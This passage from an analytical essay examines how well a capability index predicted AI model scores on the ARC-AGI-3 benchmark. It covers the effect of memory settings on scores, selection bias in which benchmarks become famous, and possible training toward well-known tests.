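| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 0.20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 30.2% |

The four models in the launch paper (Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) were among the best in the world when the test came out in March 2026. Nobody could have predicted their scores from their index values alone, because the index doesn't measure how hard a new test is. A forecaster who assumed that the games were about as hard for these models as a typical benchmark might have guessed 50% and been wrong by almost 50 points.

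The launch scores didn't settle the matter either. Under the formula above, a score of 0.5% means that α(D − C) is about 5.3. If α is 0.1 per index point, the benchmark's difficulty is 53 points above Claude Opus 4.6, but if α is 0.5, it is only 11 points above. The best models had been gaining 14 points a year, which would put the leading model in November about 11 points above Opus 4.6. The formula gives that model a score of 1.5% if α is 0.1 and 53% if α is 0.5, although both values fit the launch result equally well. Ho and colleagues had warned of a similar problem and suspected that their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks on which nearly all models fail.

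By July, ARC-AGI-3 scores were clearly rising steeply with the index. GPT-5.6 Sol was only 2.4 index points above GPT-5.5 but scored 18 times as high. Claude Opus 5 then scored almost four times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol, although the difference in their index values is well within the margin of error. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between the index and ARC-AGI-3 is 0.70, close to the typical correlation between two established benchmarks. Among the seven that scored below 1%, it is only 0.36, as expected when tiny differences decide the order. The index was therefore a reasonable guide to which models would make progress first, but a very poor guide to how high they would score.

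### The set-up changed the score as well

The scores were low partly because of how the test handled the models' memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarise old material, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a higher score, but it also uses these settings in its own products.

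ARC Prize now reports results from two set-ups. In the standard one, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, which allows a fair comparison between companies. The adapted one uses the developer's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this model, released in September, scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in the adapted one. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the adapted set-up and, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), 70.3% in the standard one.

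Eight months after the launch, a forecaster who expected the most capable models to do well would have been right. But the same model's score differed by 30 points depending on its memory settings, a difference that an overall capability score can't predict. Even scores on a closely related test were an unreliable guide. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2, which uses fixed puzzles instead of games, but at 2.6% and 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3. The list doesn't show which set-up produced each score, so memory settings may explain some of the ARC-AGI-3 gap.

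### Tests chosen because models fail them

ARC-AGI-3 is not a random sample of unfamiliar tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes being hard for AI and easy for people as an important characteristic of ARC-AGI tasks, and the foundation used early trials with AI systems to guide the design of the third version. Epoch AI suspects that, more generally, benchmarks attract attention when the top models do badly on them.

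The launch scores of ARC-AGI-3 show that highly rated models can fail at a new kind of task, but not how common such failures are. Suppose the best models' scores on 100 new kinds of task were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, with an average of 50%. People who heard about only the ten lowest scores would see an average of about 5% and might conclude that models can't handle anything new.

Selection may also distort the later rise. Scores that start near zero have a lot of room to rise, and developers have a reason to work on a famous test. The foundation believes that developers' training data already covered the two earlier versions well. For instance, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the colour numbering of ARC puzzles correctly although the prompt didn't include it. The foundation designed the private games in ARC-AGI-3 to differ from the public ones, which makes such preparation harder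 but can't rule it out. If developers did train for such games, the rise to 100% overstates how much models improved on unfamiliar tasks in general.

To estimate the size of these biases, researchers would need tasks chosen without regard to how models perform on them. The Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, comes somewhat closer to this, and the first scores on it were also very low. Selection by test makers is therefore probably not the whole reason highly rated models fail at new tasks, though a freelance benchmark that agents had passed immediately might never have become well known.
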